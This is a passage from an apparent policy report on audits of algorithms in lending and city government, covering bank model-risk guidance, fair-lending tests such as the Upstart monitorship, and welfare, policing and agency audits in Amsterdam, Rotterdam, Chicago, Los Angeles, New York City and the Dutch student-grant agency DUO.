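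2. If the validators find serious faults, the bank should not use the model until it has fixed them, or should use it only under tight limits. If the bank has too little data to validate the model in time, it should record that and add other controls.
3. Once the model is in use, staff monitor whether changes in products, customers or the economy have made it less reliable.
4. Validators compare predictions with outcomes. If the model predicted that 5 per cent of a group of loans would default and 9 per cent did, they check whether the error exceeds the limit the bank has set. If errors keep exceeding it, the bank should rebuild the model.
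5. The bank reviews every model at least once a year and validates any important change.

This gives validators more influence than many internal auditors have. The OCC suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their work and judging their influence by whether the bank had changed models because of them. It also warned that staff who use a model are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

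The regulators were mainly concerned with banks' losses, though, not with discrimination against borrowers. A bank can find bad loans by comparing predictions with outcomes, but it can't find wrongful rejections this way because it never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

### What replaced the 2011 guidance

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Banks should still validate models, monitor them and compare predictions with outcomes, but the new guidance is looser.

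| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All sizes, with less work for simpler operations | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Use before validation | Acceptable with extra controls if validation is not feasible | Also acceptable with extra controls if the business need is urgent |
| Repeat reviews | At least once a year | As often as the model and its use require |
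| Independence | Validators should have no stake in the result | Validators need "sufficient independence" |

The most important change may be that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. A bank now has more room to launch a lending model before the validators have finished.

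The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that uses a language model to summarise loan applications has to work out suitable controls itself. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use such systems.

### How to test lending for discrimination

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other traits. Intentional discrimination, or disparate treatment, includes using a "close proxy", a variable that helps predict repayment only or largely because it correlates with a protected trait. Disparate impact is discrimination that does not require intent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Act, stopped recognising disparate impact in July 2026,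 but the usual fair-lending tests were developed from that doctrine.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), a law firm's report on an online lender, sets out three questions for testers:

1. Does the model disproportionately harm a protected group?
2. Does the model serve a legitimate business need?
3. If the answer to both is yes, would a less discriminatory alternative still serve that need?

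To answer the first question, testers need to know each applicant's race, but US lenders generally may not ask for it except on mortgages and some business loans. Testers can estimate it instead. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the firm's final report, notes that the CFPB has used a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines an applicant's surname and address. The chance that a person with surname *s* who lives in area *g* belongs to group *r* is

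*P*(*r* | *s*, *g*) = *P*(*r* | *s*) × *P*(*g* | *r*) / *T*,

where *P*(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, *P*(*g* | *r*) is the share of the group's members who live in that area, and *T* is the sum of the same product over all groups. Suppose that 40 per cent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 per cent are white, and that the area is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The chance that the applicant is Black is (0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.67. The tester can then count the applicant as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a white one.

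Estimating race from surname and neighbourhood can hide a gap in approval rates. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants share a surname and a neighbourhood, so the method gives each of them a 50 per cent chance of being Black. If the lender approves 40 of the Black applicants and 60 of the white ones, the estimated approval rate is 50 per cent for both groups. Real applicants' surnames and neighbourhoods vary more, so the estimates are more likely to understate the gap than to hide it completely. They can also overstate it if lenders approve Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same surname and neighbourhood. New York City does not allow estimated race in its hiring audits, but without it nobody could test most consumer lending for racial gaps.

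The tester next compares the groups' approval rates, using the same impact ratio as in hiring. Relman Colfax investigates further if the gap is statistically significant and the ratio is below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the usual 0.80. It does not adjust for credit scores or income at this stage, because a lender might be able to use even a legitimate criterion in a less discriminatory way.

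For prices, the tester divides the difference between two groups' average interest rates by the standard deviation of all the rates. If Black borrowers pay 17 per cent on average, white borrowers pay 15.5 per cent and the standard deviation is 6 points, the result is 1.5 / 6 = 0.25. Relman Colfax treats a figure above 0.30 as large enough to matter, so this difference would not lead to a search for a better model, even though it costs a borrower about $150 a year on a $10,000 balance.

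To search for an alternative, the tester removes different combinations of variables, adjusts the settings that control how the model learns, and retrains the model each time. A computer can produce many candidates this way. The tester measures each one's accuracy and group disparities, and rejects any that creates a serious new disparity for another group. The remaining candidates are often slightly less accurate than the original, because the developer built the original to be as accurate as possible.

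### A worked example

An invented lender has 10,000 applicants, and a tester has found an alternative to its current model.

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 4,800 of 8,000 (60%) | 4,720 of 8,000 (59%) |
| Black applicants approved | 960 of 2,000 (48%) | 1,080 of 2,000 (54%) |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Past loans predicted correctly | 88.0% | 87.8% |

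The alternative greatly reduces the disparity but is 0.2 percentage points less accurate. To see whether that loss matters, the tester divides the past loans into five parts, trains each model on four and tests it on the fifth. The tester repeats this until every part has been used for testing, which gives five results for each model.

| Correct predictions | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Average |
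|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 87.1% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 87.4% | 88.3% | 88.0% |
| Alternative | 86.8% | 88.7% | 88.0% | 87.3% | 88.2% | 87.8% |

The tester could use the results to estimate how much the current model's average might vary by chance. Its standard error is about 0.33 points, which gives a range of 87.7 to 88.3 per cent. The alternative's average of 87.8 per cent falls inside that range, so a tester using this "range test" would accept the alternative.

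The tester could instead compare the two models on each of the five parts of the data. The current model is more accurate on all five, by 0.1 to 0.3 points, and the standard error of the average difference is about 0.04 points. A tester who uses this "paired test" would conclude that the alternative is less accurate and might reject it.

Both calculations are correct, but neither shows whether the loss would matter to the business. With about 5,800 loans, a drop of 0.2 percentage points means roughly 12 more wrong predictions. If all 12 were loans that defaulted, at a cost of $4,000 each, the lender would lose $48,000. In return, it would approve 120 more Black applicants and 80 fewer white ones.

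Each test also has a weakness as a rule for choosing models. The range test becomes more lenient when the accuracy results are noisy, so a lender with little data would have to accept larger losses of accuracy. The paired test becomes stricter as the amount of data grows, until even a trivial loss rules out an alternative. A lender can avoid both problems by deciding in advance how much accuracy it is willing to give up. Relman Colfax reports that some lenders do this, for example by accepting any alternative whose score on a standard accuracy measure falls by less than 5 per cent.

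### The monitor at Upstart

Upstart and its monitor, Relman Colfax, also disagreed about which test to use. Upstart's online platform uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans for banks and investors, and its model considers applicants' education as well as their finances. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants who had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but in December 2020 it reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let Relman Colfax test its model.

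Upstart had a say in choosing the monitor, so this was a contracted audit. But two of the company's critics were also parties to the agreement, and the monitor published four reports between 2021 and 2024, with commercially sensitive details removed.

Before the tests began, Upstart changed its model to group colleges by their graduates' income instead of their students' average admission test scores. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where at least 80 per cent of students belong to one racial minority would, as a group, rank equally with the rest. A college in that group whose graduates earn 10 per cent more than the group's average now counts as 10 per cent above average overall.

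The monitor found no evidence that any single variable was a close proxy for race, sex or age, though it could not rule out that combinations of variables inside the model acted as proxies. Price differences stayed below the monitor's threshold, but the impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in data from early 2021 and early 2022. Upstart called such disparities "an industry-wide challenge", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

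The monitor then searched for alternatives and concentrated on two, which it called Model 2 and Model 4. It measured accuracy in points on Upstart's confidential scale of prediction error.

| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Applicants who accept a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

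The monitor used the range test to set a limit of 10 points. Model 2 met this limit, but Model 4 did not. Model 2 predicted defaults as well as Upstart's model did and would have raised the impact ratio for Black applicants. Model 4 would have brought every tested group's ratio to at least 0.90. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's model predicts perfectly, which the monitor knew was untrue.

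Another experiment suggested that small differences in accuracy may not last. An alternative model was 8.9 points less accurate than a simplified version of Upstart's model on loans from 2014 to 2018, but only 0.4 points less accurate on loans from early 2019. The monitor was cautious about this result, partly because it had used some of the later data to choose the alternative's variables.

Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished, so the monitor could not recommend Model 2. It instead recommended that Upstart apply the same search and range test to future versions.

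Upstart refused to adopt the range test and preferred a paired comparison. It argued that its business depends on the most accurate predictions possible, because investors who lose money will invest elsewhere. The monitor replied that Upstart already accepted uncertainty in its own model's performance, so it could hardly object to an alternative likely to perform within the same range. The monitor also warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model, and that its testing could become "window-dressing". Both sides had a reasonable statistical case, and the monitor accepted that a court could side with Upstart. It knew of no ruling on a directly comparable case.

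Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It tests for disparities before every model update and looks for alternatives when a ratio falls below 0.90. It also developed a new search method, in which a second model detects disparities and the lending model is trained to reduce them. It planned to use this method mainly when a ratio is below 0.80. In a statement on the dispute, Upstart acknowledged that the monitor had not validated its claim that its approach could lead to substantial improvements.

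The reports are therefore good evidence that Upstart tests its models more thoroughly, but they do not show that it approved more Black applicants as a result. The monitor's work ended in March 2024 with the publication of the final report, which gives no approval rates for the period after the changes.

### Apple Card: complaints that data did not support

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders reported a similar experience. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, raised both women's limits within days, and New York's financial regulator opened an investigation.

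According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), investigators read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. Their regression analysis found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar application outcomes. The investigators found no violation of fair-lending law. For each complaint, Goldman Sachs could identify lawful reasons for its decision, such as a lower credit score. Some spouses who shared their finances had different credit histories because, for example, only one of them was named on the mortgage.

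This was an independent post-deployment audit with far better data than the complainants had. But the regression was narrower than the monitor's tests at Upstart, because it would not reveal a gap caused by, say, women's shorter credit histories. The department did not publish average credit limits for men and women, or a search for a less discriminatory model. It acknowledged that credit scores can reflect past discrimination even when lenders use them lawfully.

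Goldman Sachs and Apple treated some applicants better afterwards, even though the investigation found no violation. Goldman Sachs dropped a rule that made customers wait six months before appealing their credit limit, and Apple began explaining on its website how the bank sets credit terms. In June 2020 the companies started a programme that tells some rejected applicants how to qualify. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card. The department did not report how many were women, or how many would have qualified without the programme.

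### Earnest: a settlement that requires testing

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with Massachusetts (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The attorney general alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest denied breaking the law, and no court ruled on the allegations.

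Education data was part of the dispute at Earnest, as it was at Upstart. Earnest's settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, titled *Assurance of Discontinuance*, says that the company's refinancing model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders.

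Other allegations concerned how staff worked with the models, which an audit of the models alone would have missed. Until 2018, staff could overrule a model's recommendation without recording why, and could offer a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. When they rejected an applicant, they chose the official reasons from a menu that lacked some of the real ones.

The settlement requires yearly fair-lending tests, with extra tests after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. Earnest must keep each applicant's data, the model's prediction and the final decision, and retain underwriting records for four years. It must also review its own compliance, correct any faults and report to the attorney general, then report again in each of the next three years. These are sensible terms for future audits, but Earnest does not have to hire an outside auditor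 or publish its results.

The settlement probably changed little about the two disputed practices, because Earnest had stopped using the college default rate in September 2017 and the immigration rule in June 2023. It does prevent Earnest from bringing them back. The published documents give no approval rates by race, so they cannot show how many applicants the practices harmed or whether later applicants did better. The attorney general may use the $2.5 million to compensate borrowers but does not have to.

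### Why lenders now have less reason to test

Federal regulators now put much less pressure on lenders to look for disparate impact. The CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from its credit discrimination rules in November 2025 and published the final version with few changes on 22 April 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The CFPB now reads the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as covering only intentional discrimination, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept that reading of the Act.

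When the OCC replaced SR 11-7, it also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. Relman Colfax had cited that bulletin to support replacing a variable with a less discriminatory one that predicts comparably well.

The new rule also restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which let lenders offer better terms to disadvantaged groups. Upstart had proposed one during its dispute with the monitor. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) argues that the rule practically eliminates such programmes at for-profit lenders.

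The law firm Winthrop & Weinstine expects that the changes could reduce banks' compliance costs and legal risk (*CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, 2026). The changes also make fair-lending testing less attractive, because federal examiners may no longer ask for it and a lender that finds a fairer model but rejects it still creates evidence that a state attorney general could use.

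Lenders still have some reasons to keep testing. Intentional discrimination remains illegal under the Act, so they need to check for close proxies. The CFPB's rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in 2015, so mortgage lenders can still face those claims. States can also act under their own laws. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* (2025) describes the Earnest case as an example of states enforcing the law while federal agencies do less. Some of the Massachusetts allegations relied on the federal Act, but the attorney general also alleged that using the college default rate was unfair under state consumer law.

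Testing can also make a lender money. Relman Colfax found that Upstart's model overestimated how many borrowers would default, and that Model 4 overestimated the least. A lender that corrects such errors can find good customers its current model rejects. But this gives lenders a reason to adopt a fairer model only if it is also profitable. When a fairer model for personal loans or credit cards would be slightly less profitable, the main pressure to adopt it now comes from the states and from the possibility that courts will reject the CFPB's reading.

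## City governments: audits of welfare, policing and agency algorithms

People who need welfare can't apply to a different city agency or choose another police force, as a rejected borrower can try another lender. Cities also answer to courts of audit, comptrollers and inspectors general, which don't oversee most lenders and employers. These auditors can examine an agency without an invitation and usually publish their findings. Several have now examined algorithms, though in some cities the agency had stopped using the algorithm before the report came out.

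### Amsterdam: a welfare model that failed its pilot

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and decides whether to send it to the investigations department. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit their home unannounced. In more than half of these cases they find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's decision. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

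The city later gave its code and several versions of the model to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical details. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of the MIT Technology Review story, covers the arguments inside and outside city hall.

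Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, the number of addresses on file and earlier benefits, and flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. This was a problem from the start because investigators had labelled more than half of those cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of beneficiaries. The city also admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

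The developers then had to decide what would count as bias. The table gives Lighthouse's results for the first model on four measures.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

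Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The figures imply that investigators had judged about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch cases in this data worth investigating, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch cases. When these rates differ between groups, reducing the gap on one measure usually widens it on another. Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it considered needless investigations the main harm and wanted each group to bear an equal share of them.

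The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 before anyone acted on its scores. Staff re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants, so this was close to a silent trial. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 per cent more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

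The city also tested its caseworkers for bias in the same way, which few organisations do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each training case counted. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants' cases with real errors and more weight to those without, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The retrained model therefore learned a weaker link between errors and the characteristics that non-Western applicants tended to share. On the same test data, it now wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, and internal tests suggested that it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

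The correction covered only nationality. Lighthouse found that parents caring full-time for children were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that the correction widened this gap. The city later said that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

### The objections and the live pilot

Amsterdam's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but in March 2022 it called for the experiment to end. Its members considered it disproportionate to score every applicant when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal treatment of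 migrants overall could still leave migrant women worse off. The elected city council learned of the project only in the month when officials had planned to start the pilot.

According to Lighthouse, the pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Investigators now acted on the system's flags, so it was already deployed by this report's definitions, although the city had not yet committed to using it permanently.

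Smart Check failed at both of its main tasks. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking out applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

The extra investigations probably happened because the cut-off of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants, as the model had learned from data in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have raised the cut-off. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Lighthouse reports no significance test for it. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women, chance alone would produce a gap that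 large about 16 per cent of the time.

The accounts also differ on whether the city could compare the model with caseworkers. In MIT Technology Review's story, a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications.

The project team wanted about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

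This is good evidence that a test can stop a system. The official had the power to end the project, and he later told the council he did so because of the bias the pilot had found. But the city was also nervous, because a national algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, and the national government had resigned over the scandal in 2021. A less nervous city might have given the team its extra year.

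Whether applicants are better off is less clear. Stopping the pilot spared future applicants a model that flagged too many people for investigation. But the city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

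The journalists' own audit depended on the city's cooperation because data protection law prevented Amsterdam from releasing individual records. Lighthouse designed the tests, the city ran them, and the journalists received totals for eight demographic groupings. The city could have invented the numbers, though Lighthouse saw no sign of it and the results largely matched the city's unpublished reports. The city also could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some of the new figures differed slightly from those it had published.

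### Rotterdam: an audit of a model already in use

Rotterdam used a similar model to choose which welfare recipients to call in for reinvestigation. The model had been in use for some time before the city's Court of Audit, a public body that examines how Rotterdam is governed, carried out the first serious outside check.

Rotterdam's court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") in April 2021. According to the report's summary, nobody had overall responsibility for the city's algorithms, and the city had no complete list of them. Officials did not check whether an algorithm worked better than the method it replaced. Welfare recipients invited to an investigation could not find out what part the fraud model had played. The court also warned that the model could produce biased results, for example because it used low literacy, which could stand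 in for a protected trait.

Gemeente.nu, a trade publication for Dutch local government, also reports that the city had trained the model only on recipients it had already reinvestigated. If officials had previously investigated some groups more readily than others, the model would learn from that pattern.

The court warned of a risk of bias but did not measure how many people in each group the model wrongly selected. Rotterdam had not measured this either, and it told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Lighthouse's journalists tested for this in an investigation published in 2023. According to Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the model ranked people partly by their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, and it targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds.

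Accounts conflict on what ended the model's use. Gemeente.nu says the city switched it off immediately after the 2021 audit. The MIT Technology Review story credits the journalists' 2023 investigation with eventually forcing a suspension. The earlier date is more likely, because Wired, which published the 2023 investigation with Lighthouse, also reported that Rotterdam had paused the model in 2021. If so, the journalists showed how the model had discriminated after the city had already stopped using it.

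The city also faced other pressure in 2021. Within days of the audit's publication, the trade union federation FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) wrote to the city council to demand a halt to the profiling of residents. Members of the national parliament put questions to the government the day after publication (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2021). Both were reacting to the court's report, so the audit seems to have started the process. But the childcare benefits scandal was still recent, and the same report might have had less effect five years earlier.

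The audit's influence on how Rotterdam manages algorithms is easier to trace. The city accepted all six of the court's recommendations. Three months later, the city administration responded to the report with a plan to hire an algorithm expert and set up an advisory board (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2021).

In a follow-up audit, the court was less critical but still found large gaps. It identified more than 60 algorithms that might carry risks, many of them missing from the public register. According to Gemeente.nu, the register listed only eight high-risk and 12 low-risk algorithms that September. The court also called internal oversight weak and objected that civil servants, rather than elected politicians, were deciding how much ethical risk to accept. The city revised its rules again in October 2025, and Gemeente Rotterdam (2025) cites the court's advice among the reasons.

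The link between an audit and a change in practice is clearer in Nissewaard, a smaller Dutch municipality that used a welfare-fraud algorithm from a company called Totta Data Lab. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, reviewed the algorithm and found that it gave different results for the same input. TNO also concluded that it was hard to check whether the company met legal requirements, such as those on transparency. The national government told parliament in 2021 that these conclusions had led Nissewaard to stop using the algorithm (Tweede Kamer, 2021). Inconsistent results for the same person are harder for officials to defend than a disputed definition of fairness.

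### Police lists in Los Angeles and Chicago

Two US police departments used scoring systems to single out people for special attention. Both dropped the systems around the time of a report by an inspector general, an official who investigates a public body from outside its chain of command.

| | Los Angeles | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| System | "Chronic offender" list, part of a programme called LASER | Strategic Subject List and a later risk model |
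| Purpose | To direct officers to people thought likely to commit violent crime | To estimate who was likely to shoot someone or be shot |
| Department stopped using it | August 2018 (suspended) | 1 November 2019 |
| Inspector general's report | March 2019 | January 2020 |
| After the report | The police chief ended LASER in April 2019 | The system stayed closed |

In Los Angeles, analysts gave people points for factors such as gang membership, being on parole and earlier arrests with a handgun, plus a point for each recent contact with police that officers considered significant. People on the list attracted more police stops, which could add to their points. The inspector general found that police divisions chose people inconsistently. About 44 per cent of those on the list had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had never been arrested for a gun crime.

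LASER was suspended seven months before the report, when campaigners were already demanding an end to the programme, but the report may have made the suspension permanent. The chief closed LASER a month after publication, when the police commission and the public had the figures. The inspector general also examined PredPol, software that predicted where crimes would happen, and could not establish from the available data whether it worked. The department kept PredPol for another year, then dropped it in April 2020, citing budget pressure in the pandemic.

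Chicago's inspector general found that the police department's risk scores were unreliable and could penalize people for arrests that never led to a conviction. The department had not properly trained officers to use the scores and had weak controls on who could see them. It had stopped using the system nearly three months before the report came out, so the published report did not cause the closure, though the inquiry may have. The report was still useful as a warning against building a similar system.

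Long before that, in 2016, a team from RAND, a research institute, studied an early version of Chicago's list and found that people on it were no less likely to be shot than similar people left off it. They were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, which suggests that officers used the list to find suspects instead of protecting people at risk. The city kept using such scores for about three more years.

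### New York City: an audit and its follow-up

An inspector general or court of audit can examine one algorithm in depth only if someone knows it exists, and in New York City that has been difficult to find out. In February 2023, State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli published an audit of how the city managed AI from January 2019 to November 2022. The audit covered the police, education and buildings departments and the Administration for Children's Services, which handles child protection.

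DiNapoli concluded that the city had no effective system for governing AI. *State comptroller* (2023), an article in the New York politics magazine City & State, reports that none of the four agencies had a formal policy for tracking the purpose or results of its tools. Only the children's agency kept detailed records. City agencies reported 23 tools in 2020, but the city published only 16. The education department had not reported a program that uses AI to write personal lesson plans.

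Some agencies relied on somebody else's checks. The police said that NIST had evaluated their face recognition tool, but the state's auditors found no evidence that the police had reviewed NIST's results or decided how accurate the tool had to be. The buildings department lets approved inspectors use AI to examine the fronts of buildings, but it did not believe it was responsible for overseeing this, so it did not know which tools the inspectors used.

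New York City's earlier attempt began with a 2019 executive order that created an official to manage algorithms and required policies for their ethical use. In 25 months the city produced a way to report tools but no rules for using them fairly. The new mayor, Eric Adams, abolished the post in 2022.

After the audit, the city's Office of Technology and Innovation published a plan with 37 actions. By October 2025, the office's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025) listed 27 as complete, eight as in progress and two as still to come. The finished items include a steering committee, definitions, guiding principles and listening sessions. The city had not finished its process for assessing a tool's risks before use or its monitoring of tools already in operation, which probably matter more to the people affected than most of the finished items combined.

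A follow-up audit by DiNapoli's staff, published on 27 August 2026, rated all three of the 2023 recommendations "partially implemented", according to Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site. As of April, the city still had no requirements for approving AI tools and no procedures for ensuring data quality or monitoring accuracy and bias. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that risk assessments took place on a "consultative or voluntary basis", so agencies could decide whether to have a tool assessed. The city also lacked a formal process for complaints from the public.

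Three and a half years passed between the two reports. The follow-up audit at least made the delay visible. Without it, the city could have cited its 27 completed actions and let the public assume they included the most important ones.

### What the city's inventory shows

Local Law 35 requires New York City agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. A tool must be reported if it uses AI or similar data analysis, helps make decisions, and materially affects the public. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools for 2025, up from 55 the year before and 31 in 2022. As of November, this was still the latest edition, according to *AI and the City* (2026), an article in the urban policy journal Vital City.

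Of the 58 agencies that took part, 39 reported no tools. The police department, which has long used data, reported three. The buildings department reported none, which fits its view that its inspectors' tools are not its concern. Each entry gives the date the agency first used the tool. But agencies report on themselves, so readers cannot tell from the inventory what they have left out. DiNapoli's follow-up still found the inventory incomplete.

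The individual entries are informative but incomplete. One describes a model that the children's agency has used since 2018 to choose about 3,000 of its roughly 50,000 yearly investigations for an extra quality review. The model predicts which children are most likely to suffer severe harm in the following two years. The entry explains who sees the results and why staff retrained the model, and it lists about 815,000 past records used for training and 205,000 for testing. It does not include the model's accuracy in that test or whether accuracy differed between groups of children. Without those results, a parent could not judge the model from the entry, though an auditor could use it to decide what to ask for.

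### An office with no opening date

In November 2025 the City Council voted 48 to 0 to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. According to City & State (2025), the wider package of laws, known as the GUARD Act, is at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's algorithms.

As described in the bills, the new office would fill most of the gaps that DiNapoli found. It would assess the risks of agencies' tools before use, receive complaints from the public and take corrective action, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), a page that tracks the bill. Two companion bills would also require it to set mandatory standards, including for fairness testing and independent evaluation, and to publish a list of the systems it has assessed (New York City Council (2025) describes all three bills). The list would not necessarily include the office's findings,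 but summaries of the results would go to the mayor and the council.

The technology office had opposed the idea. At a council hearing in October 2024, its representative warned that a new office could undo work already under way and take over duties of the city's Commission on Human Rights, according to a transcript on citymeetings.nyc (2024). The concern about duplication was reasonable, but the technology office is a poor choice to oversee AI tools because it also builds and runs them. It reported eight of its own in the 2025 inventory. It also ran MyCity, a website for city services that had cost $100 million. In the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s* MyCity system, the New York City Comptroller judged the project poorly managed and said that its AI chatbot seemed unable to give accurate or consistent information.

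The law required the city to set up the new office by June 2026. That summer, City Hall told City & State that the work was moving ahead and the budget included six positions, but it had announced nothing more about what the office would do or when. The six employees would have to assess 86 known tools, plus any that agencies have not reported.

### DUO: an audit followed by compensation

None of these city audits led to payments for people already harmed, but a national case in the Netherlands did. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, gives more money to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 it used a risk profile to decide whose address to check, sometimes with a home visit. The profile gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, in vocational education or living close to their parents.

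In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported that the students whom DUO accused of fraud overwhelmingly had a migration background. The education minister suspended the profile that month. The accounting firm PwC investigated for the government and reported in March 2024 that the checks had indirectly discriminated against these students. The minister apologised. In November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students for fines and for grants they had to repay.

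As in Los Angeles, journalists had forced the issue, and the system had stopped before the audit was finished. The audit instead helped the government justify repaying everyone whom DUO had penalised through the process. News stories about accused students could show a worrying pattern, but repaying everyone required a finding about the whole process. PwC reported an embarrassing result even though the government had hired it, but the story was already public by then, and a reassuring report would have met strong disbelief.

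Unlike most of the cities, DUO also had a record of whom it had penalised and how much each person had paid. Compensation would be much harder in Chicago, where nobody can say which police stops happened because of a score. A city that wants to be able to repair its mistakes should record each decision that an algorithm influenced.

### Why public auditors still depend on agencies

Unlike HireVue's or Facebook's auditors, public auditors do not depend on the organisation they examine for their next contract, and they can demand its records. DiNapoli needed to see both versions of the city's list to show that it had left seven reported tools off the public one.

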